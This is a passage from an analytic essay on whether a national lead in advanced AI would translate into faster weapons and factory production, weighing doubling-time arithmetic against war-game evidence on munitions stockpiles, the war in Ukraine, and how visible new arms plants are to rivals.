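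Binder's estimate that a two-year lead gives a country four times its rival's production assumes an economy that already doubles every year. His own model starts more slowly, with electricity output taking four years to double and two more to double again. Suppose two countries have equal electricity supplies and one begins its build-up two years before the other. Six years after the first one began, it would have quadrupled its supply and its rival would have doubled its own, so the lead would be worth a factor of two. Weapons output could grow faster than electricity, because arms industries are a small part of the economy and a planner could favour them. Davidson and Hadshar concede that it would take years to go from the first perfect humanoid robot to millions of them.

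Many defence analysts expect the weapons and factories that exist when a crisis begins to decide its outcome. In war games of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that CSIS published in 2023, the United States typically used up its long-range anti-ship missiles within about a week. No new plant could have opened in that time, with or without AI. Altman reports that heavy use of munitions in the recent war with Iran has also made American officials worry about stockpiles. On this view, a government that wants to be ready should stockpile weapons and keep spare production lines open, because an AI lead gained during the crisis would come too late to change the supply of missiles.

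The two views disagree mainly about timing. If war came within a year or so of the AI lead, existing plants, converted factories and drone workshops would supply nearly everything. If it came five years later, the leader could have opened several rounds of new factories, and Binder's arithmetic would start to matter. Ukraine shows that a war can last long enough for both to apply. Weapons came first from stocks, then from expanded lines and drone workshops, and after more than four years shells were arriving from a plant built after the war began.

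The delay also gives the other side time to respond. Large building sites are easy to see from satellites, and a rival that saw dozens of new arms plants going up would have a year or two to start its own, buy weapons abroad, or attack before the plants opened. A leader might try to avoid this by expanding civilian industry first and converting it later. China could already do this with batteries, drones and solar panels. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to advanced AI and still win the industrial one. The drone example suggests how that might happen, as long as the state got access to good AI before its rival learned to build as fast.
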